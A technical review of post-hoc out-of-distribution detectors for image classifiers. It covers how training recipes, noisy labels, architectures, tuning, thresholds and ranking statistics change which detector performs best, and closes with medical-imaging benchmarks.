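Krumpl and colleagues name two different runners-up. They list NNGuide, ASH and fDBD directly after SCALE, but then describe GRAM as second, with a mean rank of 6.54. If GRAM is second, the other three must have mean ranks of at least 6.54, but if the list is right, NNGuide's mean rank lies somewhere between SCALE's and GRAM's. Even first place is not entirely certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for SCALE (4.08 to 6.22) and GRAM (5.84 to 7.24) overlap.

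MSP, MSP with a tuned temperature, KL matching and GradNorm all rank low. These rankings are only for detecting new classes, so they are not evidence against using MSP to detect the classifier's own mistakes.

The mean rank also doesn't show how much a detector's position varies. If the intervals are of the usual kind, their widths imply that SCALE's rank had a standard deviation of about four places across the networks, and GRAM's about 2.6. SCALE, ASH, ReAct and GradNorm were at or near their best on the baseline. So was DICE, which uses only the strongest contributions to each logit. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these methods are over-specialised, because their developers probably designed and tested them on ordinarily trained networks.

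GRAM and fDBD lost little when the training changed. Relative to the baseline, GRAM's AUROC fell by 1.74% on average (standard deviation 3.24) and fDBD's by 2.17% (standard deviation 2.38). GRAM's standard deviation is larger than its average loss, so it probably beat its baseline result on some of the networks.

### What label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix do to the scores

Many modern training recipes discourage the network from being very confident. Label smoothing does this by sharing a little of the correct class's target probability among all the classes. MixUp blends two training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the patch's area.

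These targets limit how far the correct logit should lead the others. With ordinary labels, increasing the lead always reduces the loss. With 10% smoothing and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the lead is log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and any further increase raises the loss. For a blend of 70% zebra and 30% horse, the best lead of the zebra logit over the horse logit is only log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

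This kind of training therefore rewards the network less for producing very high logits on clear photographs of known classes. The targets don't control the logits of new classes, so the largest logit may fall less for an okapi, a new class, than for a zebra, a known one, or not fall at all. Krumpl and colleagues found that the largest logits of ImageNet photographs and iNaturalist images overlapped more and more under these recipes. The table gives the FPR95 of two scores, where lower is better. The TorchVision 2 recipe, from a widely used software library, combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing and other techniques.

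| Training | Accuracy | FPR95, MLS | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Accuracy rises down the table, while ReAct and MLS both get worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. ReAct starts well ahead of MLS but ends behind it, so ReAct's clipping probably hurts detection on the last network. The experiment does not isolate the effect of label smoothing, which appears only as one part of TorchVision 2.

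The features also shrink, to an average length of 76% of the baseline's with MixUp, 48% with CutMix and 34% with TorchVision 2. TorchVision 2 increases the share of near-zero activations more than a hundredfold and spreads the features' variation over about twice as many directions as in the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues' description of the features as progressively compressed is therefore true of their size but not always of their dimension.

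Sparse features undermine ReAct's assumption that extreme activations are a sign of new classes. Suppose again that the zebra logit is the sum of six activations. After training that produces sparse features, a zebra photograph might have activations of (3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), for a logit of 5, and an okapi photograph (1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), for a logit of 2.9. Clipping at 1 reduces the zebra's logit to 2 and the okapi's to 2.7, so the okapi now scores higher. SCALE and ASH-S also depend on how evenly the activation is spread.

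MLS, energy and the feature norm in GradNorm rely on the difference in feature size between known and new classes, so they work less well when that difference is lost. Halving every image's features would do little harm, because the order of the scores, and therefore AUROC, would stay almost unchanged.

fDBD makes less use of that difference. Because it divides by the distance from the mean feature vector, features twice as far from the mean get roughly the same score if they point the same way. KNN removes length altogether. GRAM measures its normal ranges afresh on each network's training images, and it draws on many layers instead of only the last.

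GRAM's use of earlier layers may matter most for simple images that are very different from the training images. Results varied most between the 56 networks on the extreme and synthetic sets, although these are supposed to be easy to detect. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the final layer may no longer contain the information needed to recognise such images. GRAM's results were notably stable on these sets, which fits that explanation.

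### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

An accurate classifier has presumably learned better features, so one might expect it to be better at detecting new classes as well. In the 56-network study, average AUROC rises with accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19% and falls beyond it. A selection of the networks shows how loose the connection is:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC, 21 detectors |
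|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest version | 54.55% | 70.62% |
| Stylised images only | 60.22% | 84.65% |
| Adversarial, weaker version | 62.86% | 79.85% |
| Original recipe | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

MixUp and AugMix have almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by more than five points. Those of A1 and A1h, two related training recipes from the image-model library timm, differ by nine points. Only AugMix and AutoAugment, which also alters training images, beat the baseline's average AUROC, both by less than one point.

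Krumpl and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 up to the baseline's accuracy and −0.082 from there on. The second figure understates the decline because the calculation treats every detector and dataset category as a separate observation, and the differences among these obscure the differences among networks. When each network counts once, with its average AUROC, the correlation is about −0.58 among the 27 networks at or above the baseline's accuracy. Many of the 27 come from related recipes, so even this figure is a better description of this collection than of training in general.

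The rise comes mostly from adversarial training. Stronger pixel changes lower accuracy and reduce the gaps between logits, and detection gets worse at the same time. The correlation is 0.38 within the adversarial group but not significant among networks trained with other augmentations, other pretraining or newer recipes. The network trained on stylised images is less accurate than the weaker adversarial network in the table but has a higher AUROC.

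Calibration is also a poor guide to how well a model detects out-of-distribution inputs. Krumpl and colleagues found an overall correlation of only −0.17 between AUROC and calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. That correlation comes almost entirely from the adversarially trained models. It is −0.33 within that group, but close to zero within the groups that used other augmentations, other pretraining or newer training recipes.

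### Reconciling this with earlier studies

Krumpl and colleagues cite earlier studies that found accuracy and detection improve together. Vaze and colleagues (2022) reported a significant correlation in *Open-Set Recognition*, and Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found a similar one across a large collection of pretrained networks when they used MSP as the score.

Those studies compared networks with different architectures. A larger or better-designed network may recognise known classes more accurately and represent new ones more distinctly. Krumpl and colleagues held the architecture fixed, so their gains in accuracy came from training techniques, several of which reduce the differences that detectors use. The results are compatible because moving to a stronger architecture may help detection, while adding CutMix to a given architecture may harm it.

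The benefit of higher accuracy also depends on the score. MSP tends to confuse misclassified images of known classes with new classes, so higher accuracy alone raises its AUROC. Based on the averages given earlier for correctly and incorrectly labelled images, each additional point of accuracy adds about 0.23 points to MSP's AUROC, 0.05 to KNN's and almost nothing to GRAM's. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% would add 4.6 points to MSP's AUROC even if the scores of correct and incorrect images stayed the same. TorchVision 2's accuracy gain of 4.73 points over the baseline would add only 1.1, which a change in the logits can easily cancel.

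Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give the same explanation for MSP. Its results followed classifier accuracy more closely than those of the other 19 detectors they tested. MSP's ability to separate misclassified images from new images did not improve with accuracy, so the benefit of higher accuracy came from having fewer misclassified images in the test.

Hongjun Wang, Vaze and Han had already reported a negative correlation for large-scale tests in 2024. Krumpl and colleagues point out that this study covered a narrow set of models trained with examples of outliers, and that it missed the rise at lower accuracies.

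### Training on wrong labels

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues lowered accuracy in a different way, by using wrong training labels. Real training sets often contain them, because annotators make mistakes or software collects the labels from websites. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with either 100 or 20 classes, and Clothing1M, which contains pictures from shopping sites. Each dataset had a clean set of labels and at least one real noisy set, in which between 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong.

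They also created two synthetic versions of each noisy set. One spreads the errors evenly, and the other reproduces how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. This gave 22 sets of labels: four clean, six with real errors and 12 synthetic. They trained three architectures on each set: ResNet-18, a small transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. With three random seeds and two stopping points for each combination, this produced 396 classifiers (22 × 3 × 3 × 2). The new-class images came from seven sources, including digits, satellite pictures and food.

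Even with 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors fell by more than five points. The table shows the best AUROC that each score reached on any of the 18 classifiers trained on the same labels, first with clean labels and then with real errors at the highest rate:

| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
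|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| GradNorm | 86.2 | 84.1 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 79.7 | 75.3 |
| KNN | 93.6 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

GRAM, Mahalanobis and KNN perform best with noisy labels on all three datasets. Wrong labels can still hurt them. Mahalanobis, for example, loses about nine points on CIFAR-10, as MSP does. But the three usually start from higher scores, and on the clothing images they lose little or gain. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that distances between features depend more on what the images look like and less on what the classifier predicts.

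A detector's best score across 18 classifiers overstates how well it would work in practice, because a user without test data cannot know which classifier to pick. It also hides GRAM's main weakness. GRAM did best on ResNet-18, but its AUROC on MLP-Mixer and the small transformer was often below 50%, which is worse than guessing. This result does not contradict Krumpl and colleagues' evidence that GRAM is stable across training recipes, because that evidence comes mainly from one convolutional architecture.

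At the same error rate, real and synthetic errors in the training labels led to similar accuracy but different detection. With 17% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, MSP's best AUROC was 85.1% when the errors were real and 80.7% when they were synthetic and spread evenly. Most detectors performed better with real errors, which tend to affect particular classes and ambiguous images. The classifier can remain confident about the other images, whereas evenly spread errors lower its confidence everywhere.

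The classifiers in the main experiment were small, and most of the new images looked nothing like the training data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained these networks on half of the classes in a set of bird or aircraft photographs and used the other half as new images. Wrong labels again pushed AUROC towards 50%.

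### Convolutional networks and transformers

Changing the architecture can reverse the ranking of the detectors. Krumpl and colleagues added four ViT-B/16 vision transformers, each trained only on ImageNet-1K but with a different method. They classified more accurately than the ResNets but were no better for detection. KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis, which corrects the Mahalanobis distance for how unusual an image is overall, still performed fairly well on the transformers, while the methods that reshape activations performed much worse than they had on the ResNets.

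Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a different pattern with their two networks, the convolutional VGG-13 and a vision transformer. They trained VGG-13 from scratch on small-image datasets. The transformer had already learned from a large image collection before they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the same datasets. They removed misclassified ID images before testing for new classes. They grouped the new-class sets into near, middling and far by distance in the feature space of CLIP, so the grouping did not depend on the detectors.

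On VGG-13, energy, MLS and NNGuide were regularly among the best detectors for near sets. Geometric scores such as fDBD, NNGuide and class-typical matching (CTM) led on more distant sets. CTM measures the angle between an image's features and the last-layer weights of the closest class. With more classes and more distant images, fewer detectors shared the top places.

On the transformer, GradNorm and kernel PCA stayed competitive at all three distances. Kernel PCA scales each feature vector to length one, transforms it non-linearly and measures how much of the result lies outside the main directions of the training data, somewhat like the residual in ViM. GradNorm did better with many classes and kernel PCA with few. ViM did well on near and far sets but not on those in between.

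GradNorm's success may not carry over to its standard version, because the method gained especially from an extra step that keeps only the main feature directions of the predicted class. In Averly and Chao's tests, which included a ViT-B/16, GradNorm got worse on more accurate networks, and it was among the weaker detectors on the 56 ResNets. The evidence supports trying GradNorm on a fine-tuned transformer, but not assuming that it suits transformers in general.

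VGG-13 and the transformer differ in architecture, size and pretraining, any of which could help explain their different results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not fully check whether the transformer's pretraining images included the "new" classes. The four transformers in Krumpl and colleagues' test avoid this problem because they were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

### Neural collapse as an explanation

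Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the difference by neural collapse, a regular geometric pattern that features can approach late in training. It has four parts:

1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and as far apart in direction as possible. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is then −1/(*C* − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and almost 90° for 1,000.
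3. Each class's weights in the last layer line up with its mean.
4. The classifier's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how close each network came to neural collapse. VGG-13 came close on TinyImageNet, where CTM and NNGuide performed best. On CIFAR-100, its weights and class means were less well aligned, and fDBD, which uses the actual class boundaries, was also among the best detectors. The transformer was further from collapse on every dataset, and the angle to a class mean was less useful for it.

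The mechanism is plausible. If the features of known classes sit exactly on their class means, their cosine with the nearest mean is 1, and a new image between two means has a lower cosine, so CTM separates the two perfectly. MLS also depends on feature length, because under collapse a logit is roughly proportional to the length times the cosine. Suppose a zebra, from a known class, has length 10 and cosine 1, and an okapi, from a new class, has length 16 and cosine 0.7. Leaving out the constant, MLS gives the zebra 10 and the okapi 11.2, so only CTM ranks them correctly. If the okapi's length were 6, MLS would give it 4.2, and both scores would rank them correctly.

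The example also shows that collapse cannot fully explain which score wins. Collapse describes where the features of known classes lie, but the winner depends on where new images land. A trained VGG-13 has the same degree of collapse for every test set, yet energy and MLS are among the leaders on near sets, while geometric scores are among the leaders on distant ones. Collapse may influence that change, but the test images must also contribute.

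VGG-13 was also close to collapse on CIFAR-10, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the same regular geometry to explain why energy and MLS do well there. A theory that can explain either kind of winner after the fact is hard to test unless it also predicts which one will win.

The paper's own intervention gives mixed support for a link between collapse and detection. It removed minor feature directions and measured both again. On VGG-13, this improved NNGuide and a version of CTM on middling sets, although the overall measures of collapse hardly changed. On the transformer, keeping the main directions of the predicted class made each class more compact, which is a step towards collapse. If collapse favours scores based on class means, CTM should have gained most, but GradNorm and kernel PCA did.

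The evidence so far shows that neural collapse accompanies the difference between the two networks, but not that it causes the difference. A better test would vary collapse within a single architecture, for instance by saving the same network at several points late in training, and measure whether CTM's lead over GradNorm grows as the features within each class cluster more tightly. The 56 ResNet-50s would be a useful second test because they share an architecture and training images but have visibly different features.

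## Tuning the detectors and combining results into a ranking

A published ranking of detectors begins with one score per image. Researchers then choose the detectors' settings, set a threshold, pick a measure and average over test sets and networks. Each choice can change which detector ranks first, even with the same classifier and test images.

### Which detectors have settings to tune

MSP, MLS and energy at *T* = 1 have nothing to tune. Krumpl and colleagues searched for the best settings of eight of their 21 detectors:

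| Detector | Values tried | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | Seven exponents and six numbers of top classes | 42 |
| ODIN | Four temperatures and two sizes of image change | 8 |
| ASH, SCALE | Percentiles from 65 to 95 | 7 each |
| ReAct | Percentiles from 70 to 99 | 6 |
| KNN | *k* from 50 to 1,000 | 5 |
| DICE | Percentiles from 10 to 90 | 5 |
| fDBD | With or without normalisation | 2 |

The other 13 detectors ran without a search over settings. They include ViM and NNGuide, which do have settings, so whether a detector counts as tuned depends partly on the researchers' choices.

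Researchers also choose which measure the search optimises. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier picked the settings with the best AUGRC on validation data and warned that another measure might produce different winners. The need for tuning can also affect which detectors enter a comparison. Averly and Chao left ODIN out of their main experiment because tuning it requires OOD images, and tested only an untuned version in their supplement.

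Skipping the search can also be unfair. An example script for PyTorch-OOD runs 29 detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier with several settings hard-coded. For instance, ReAct clips activations at 1.0, as in the original tests on a ResNet-50. On the script's WideResNet, 1.0 may fall at a different percentile of the activations, and a badly chosen percentile can make ReAct perform worse than no clipping.

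### Validation images that resemble the test images

OpenOOD's 2023 version sets aside images for tuning. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues use 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. For each of the two CIFAR datasets, they use 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. No class in the OOD tuning images appears in the OOD test sets.

However, the validation and test images share sources. The rest of OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, and other Tiny ImageNet classes form one of the two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR. Images from one source tend to share cropping, compression and kind of subject, so a search can find a setting that suits the whole source. Each validation set also contains only one kind of OOD image, so tuning favours far-OOD images on ImageNet-1K and near-OOD images on CIFAR.

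Suppose a detector has two possible settings and competes with a rival that has none:

| | AUROC on OpenImage-O | AUROC on SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, setting 1 | 94% | 74% |
| Detector, setting 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Rival without settings | 92% | 78% |

Tuning the detector on validation images from OpenImage-O selects setting 1, and the detector then beats its rival on the OpenImage-O test images. If the validation images were like those in SSB-hard instead, tuning would select setting 2 and the rival would win on the same test images. The rival's results don't change because it cannot be tuned on the validation images.

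To measure this advantage, researchers would have to tune the same detectors twice, once with validation images from a test source and once with images from an unrelated source, and compare the rankings. OpenOOD uses a single validation source for each benchmark, and Krumpl and colleagues follow its protocol, so neither set of results measures the advantage. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant for ODIN, but this may not hold for other detectors.

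A related experiment did measure how validation images affect the threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested two detectors on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was ODIN. The other was SNGP, which is not post-hoc because it trains a special network that ends in an approximate Gaussian process. They set the threshold in two ways. The first accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The second uses CIFAR-100 as validation data and makes the error rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 equal. The table shows the resulting errors:

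| Detector and threshold | CIFAR-10 wrongly rejected | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, from CIFAR-10 only | 5.00% | 4.30% | 11.40% | 50.92% |
| ODIN, with CIFAR-100 | 19.56% | 0.46% | 1.88% | 17.00% |
| SNGP, from CIFAR-10 only | 5.00% | 14.11% | 5.02% | 4.95% |
| SNGP, with CIFAR-100 | 16.22% | 3.19% | 0.89% | 0.77% |

With CIFAR-100 as validation data, ODIN misses far fewer house numbers but raises almost four times as many false alarms. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's two error rates are equal at 4.71%, so a threshold chosen there would reject slightly fewer CIFAR-10 images than the 5% threshold and miss at least 50.92% of the house numbers. Switching the validation set from CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet would therefore triple the misses on house numbers without changing AUROC.

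### Which images set the threshold

The two versions of FPR95 also differ in how many thresholds they use. When ID images are the positive class, as in the ODIN tests of Liang and colleagues, the same threshold applies to every OOD test set. OpenOOD's 2023 version treats OOD images as the positive class, so each test set has its own threshold, which nobody could choose before seeing the OOD test images.

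Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to fitting thresholds to the test data because a deployed system has only one threshold for all inputs. They recommend setting it on ID images or a separate OOD validation set, then keeping it fixed across all test sets. They also point out that some papers don't state which class is positive.

Averly and Chao change the reference group in another way, by setting the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly labelled ID images instead of 95% of all ID images. The baseline ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.19%, so it mislabels about 2,381 of 10,000 ID images. A threshold that accepts 95% of all 10,000 can reject only 500, so even if a score ranks every mistake at the bottom, the detector has to accept 1,881 of them, along with any new-class images that score as high as those mistakes.

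If the threshold only has to accept 95% of the correctly classified images, the same score can reject all 2,381 misclassified images and about 380 correctly classified ones. The stricter threshold also rejects more images from new classes. A score that doesn't rank misclassified images lower than correctly classified ones gains nothing, because its threshold doesn't change.

This explains why MSP, which is good at ranking mistakes low, improved the most of the five detectors in Averly and Chao's test on a ResNet-50. Averaged over eight new-class sets, its false positive rate fell to about the level of the more advanced scores. GRAM was not in that test, but it would probably gain very little because it barely distinguishes mistakes from correct labels.

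The stricter threshold also rejects more ID images, up to 28% in the example instead of 5%. That is acceptable to someone who wants reliable labels, since most of the rejected images are mislabeled, but it is a poor tradeoff for the biologist looking for a new species.

### When measures disagree

AUROC and FPR95 can favour different detectors on real images, as they did for energy and MSP on textures in the CIFAR-10 tests that introduced the energy score. The two measures can also disagree about which network is best for detection. Among Krumpl and colleagues' ten newer training recipes, timm A2 has the highest average AUROC, but timm C2 has the lowest average FPR95:

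| Recipe | AUROC (higher is better) | FPR95 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| timm A2 | 86.74% | 55.11% |
| timm C2 | 83.42% | 47.52% |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine detectors to show what AUROC leaves out. Three had nearly identical AUROCs of over 95%, but one of these gave ID and OOD images very similar scores. A small error in setting its threshold would make it either flag many ID images or miss many OOD images. Of the usual measures, only the share of OOD images missed at the 95% threshold revealed the problem.

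They propose an additional measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means OOD, and averages two error rates over all thresholds. The first is the share of ID images wrongly rejected, whose average equals the mean score of the ID images. The second is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, whose average equals one minus the mean score of the OOD images. Averaging the two gives

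AUTC = ½ − ½ × (mean OOD score − mean ID score)

AUTC, for which lower is better, depends only on the distance between the mean scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%), although ODIN has the higher AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%) and misses fewer images at the 95% threshold.

AUTC is a poor basis for ranking post-hoc scores because it depends on their scale, a limitation that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. A detector that gives every ID image 0.4 and every OOD image 0.6 has an AUTC of 0.4. Stretching these scores to 0 and 1 lowers the AUTC to 0, although both versions separate the images perfectly. Logits and distances have no natural scale from 0 to 1, so someone has to choose how to rescale them, and that choice can determine the ranking.

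### Averaging over datasets or over categories

Suppose detector X has an AUROC of 95% on each of three far-OOD sets and 70% on each of two near-OOD sets. Detector Y has 88% on each far-OOD set and 78% on each near-OOD set.

| Average | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Over the five datasets | (3 × 95 + 2 × 70)/5 = 85 | (3 × 88 + 2 × 78)/5 = 84 |
| Over the two categories | (95 + 70)/2 = 82.5 | (88 + 78)/2 = 83 |

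The first average gives near-OOD images a weight of 40%, and the second gives them 50%. Y takes the lead when that weight exceeds 7/15, or about 47%. Y is the better choice for a user who expects most unknown inputs to be near-OOD, but neither average in the table shows whether to expect that.

Some results are averaged over datasets and others over categories of dataset. The PyTorch-OOD script ranks detectors by their mean AUROC over all the test sets. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets, this mean gives far-OOD images two thirds of the weight. Krumpl and colleagues average over eight datasets in some of their results and over four categories in others. Their synthetic category contains only one dataset, so it counts for an eighth of the first average and a quarter of the second.

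Averaging ranks instead of AUROCs prevents one dataset with large differences from dominating. But a lead of 0.1 points then counts as much as a lead of 10, and the result depends on which other detectors are included. Suppose four detectors are compared on three test sets. Detector A comes first and B second on two of them, while B comes first and A last on the third. A's mean rank is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, and B's is (2 + 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.67, so B leads. If the other two detectors are removed, A comes second on the third test set. Its mean rank falls to 1.33 while B's stays at 1.67, so A leads. Adding several variants of one method can therefore change the order of two others.

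### Testing whether the ranks differ

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier illustrate the usual statistical tests with six scores for detecting a CIFAR-10 classifier's mistakes. They rank the scores by AUGRC in 15 blocks, where a block is one trained network on which all six scores perform the same task. One of the scores is a confidence that the network learns during training. The table gives the mean ranks, converted to a scale from 1 (best) to 6:

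| Score | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| GEN | 1.67 |
| Learned confidence | 2.20 |
| MSP | 3.07 |
| CTM | 3.93 |
| fDBD | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

The Friedman test asks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If all six scores were equally good, every mean rank would be close to 3.5. For *k* scores and *N* blocks, the test statistic is

Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (mean rank − (k + 1)/2)²

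Here *Q* is 46.2, whereas chance alone would give about 5. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the scores were equally good, is about 8 in a billion. The test shows that the scores differ but doesn't identify which ones.

Six scores form 15 pairs, and with that many comparisons some pairs may look different by chance. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 15, the next by 14, and so on, until a corrected value exceeds 0.05. The pair with that value and all pairs after it count as tied.

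Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then look for cliques, groups in which every pair of scores is tied and no outside score ties with every member. They report five: GEN with learned confidence, learned confidence with MSP, MSP with CTM, CTM with fDBD, and energy alone. Learned confidence ties with both GEN and MSP, although GEN and MSP differ. A tie therefore means only that the data do not separate two scores, not that the scores are equally good.

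To get a simple ranking, they select cliques from best to worst, skipping any that overlap with one already selected. GEN and learned confidence come first, MSP and CTM second, and energy third. fDBD is left out because its only clique is with CTM, which was already selected with MSP.

The boundaries between groups also depend on the formula used to compare pairs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier name Conover's test. Its standard formula, applied to their mean ranks, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between fDBD and energy, which Holm's correction raises to about 0.18. The two should therefore tie, but the published groups separate them. The appendix gives a larger standard error than Conover's, and if we use it with Holm's correction, MSP joins GEN and learned confidence in the top group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that other pairwise tests can shift the boundaries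 slightly, but here the shift determines whether MSP is in the top group.

### What the tests cannot repair

The 15 blocks in the example come from three training methods with five runs each, all on CIFAR-10. The tiny p-value is evidence that the scores would differ again if someone retrained the same networks, but not that they would differ on other datasets. *Q* grows in proportion to the number of blocks. If each training method counted as one block and the mean ranks stayed the same, *Q* would fall to 9.2 and the p-value would rise to about 0.10.

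Related test sets cause the same problem. In the main study, the middle group of new-class sets for CIFAR-10 contains house numbers, iSUN, and two versions of LSUN, one resized and one cropped. Three of these four sets show scenes, so a detector that happens to suit scene photographs gets three good ranks that largely reflect the same strength.

Statistical tests also cannot make up for too few training runs. If researchers train a single network and evaluate it on 20 datasets, they may find convincing evidence that one detector is best for that network, but they will not know whether a second training run would produce the same ranking of detectors.

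The choice of networks also affects the ranking. Fifteen of Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks were trained adversarially, so they make up 27% of the weight in every mean rank, which is far too much for someone with an ordinarily trained classifier. Averaging within each type of training first would not solve the problem, because the one network with random filters would then count as much as all 22 networks trained on altered or mixed images together.

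Leaving out part of the data is a more informative check than another significance test. Krumpl and colleagues repeated their analysis of variance, leaving out one category of test images each time. The share of the variation that came from the pairing of network and detector depended on which images were left out, but it was never negligible. It rose to about a third without the near-OOD sets and never fell below 16.5%.

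### A reporting checklist

Publishing every image's score is most useful because readers can then calculate the other measures themselves. The ImageNet-1K test set and the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD contain 99,879 images in total. At eight bytes per number, the scores of 21 detectors on one network take up about 17 megabytes.

| What to publish | What a reader can then work out |
|---|---|
| For each image, its source, true class, predicted label and score from every detector | AUROC, both versions of FPR95, AUGRC, and results for a different target |
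| The network's weights, training recipe, random seed, image preprocessing and accuracy | How a new detector performs on the same network, and whether the order depends on the training |
| All settings tried, the settings chosen, the measure optimised and a list of the validation images | Whether other validation images would lead to other settings |
| Results with default settings next to the tuned ones | How much of a detector's lead comes from tuning |
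| The threshold, the images used to set it, and the shares of correct and wrong ID labels it rejects | What the detector would cost in use, and how the errors change at another threshold |
| A separate result for every detector, test set, network and training run, including failed runs | Any other average or mean rank, with any dataset or group of networks left out |
| The weight of each test set and network in the final average | The weights at which another detector would take the lead |
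| What counts as a block, how many datasets and training runs are independent, and the p-values before and after correction | Whether the tied groups survive a different test or a stricter count of the evidence |

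## Choosing a detector for a new kind of data

Most published rankings of detectors come from photographs of animals, objects and scenes. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these rankings often do not apply to other kinds of images, such as tissue samples or plankton, and that a detector can even rate out-of-distribution images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. A small labelled sample from the new setting can expose such a failure, but telling which of two good detectors is better takes a much larger one.

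### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets, grouped into three benchmarks. The classifier in the first benchmark sorts small crops of microscope slides into dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue. The one in the second names the instrument in video frames of gallbladder surgery, and the one in the third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD images include other types of cancer, unfamiliar instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

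The table compares near-OOD AUROCs, in per cent, on these benchmarks with the OpenOOD results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | ImageNet-1K | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.4 | 55.7 | 39.0 | 84.3 | 59.7 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| MLS | 76.5 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 49.5 | 48.7 |
| MSP | 76.0 | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
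| Energy | 75.9 | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| KNN | 71.1 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |

The two scores that did worst on ImageNet-1K did best on the medical images. Other feature-based scores also did well. Mahalanobis averaged 78.6%, and ViM's residual, used without the logits, averaged 79.8%. MSP, MLS and energy were close to chance.

ViM's average covers a wide range, from 62.7% on cells to 98.4% on brain scans. On the far-OOD images of the surgery benchmark, which show bowel polyps and eye operations, it reached only 55.3%. ViM is a good detector to try first on medical images, but these results are a reason to test it before installing it.

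MDSEns, the version of Mahalanobis that combines several layers, has the highest average in the study, 96.1%. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. MDSEns uses early layers, which respond to colours and edges, so it detects a different scanner or stain well. It separated the images almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and hospital all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type changed. It also learned its layer weights from validation images from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the warning.

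The surgery benchmark shows how confidence can fail to detect unfamiliar data. The classifier's average softmax probability was 79% when it labelled known images "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to images of unfamiliar robotic instruments. The features of these instruments lay close to those of graspers, so the classifier seems to have used "grasper" as a default for instruments that fitted no other class.

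Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores have an advantage on medical images because these images vary less than photographs and fall into fewer classes, which may produce more compact features. This is plausible, but the medical benchmarks also differ from ImageNet-1K in their networks, training and new-class images, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### Plankton

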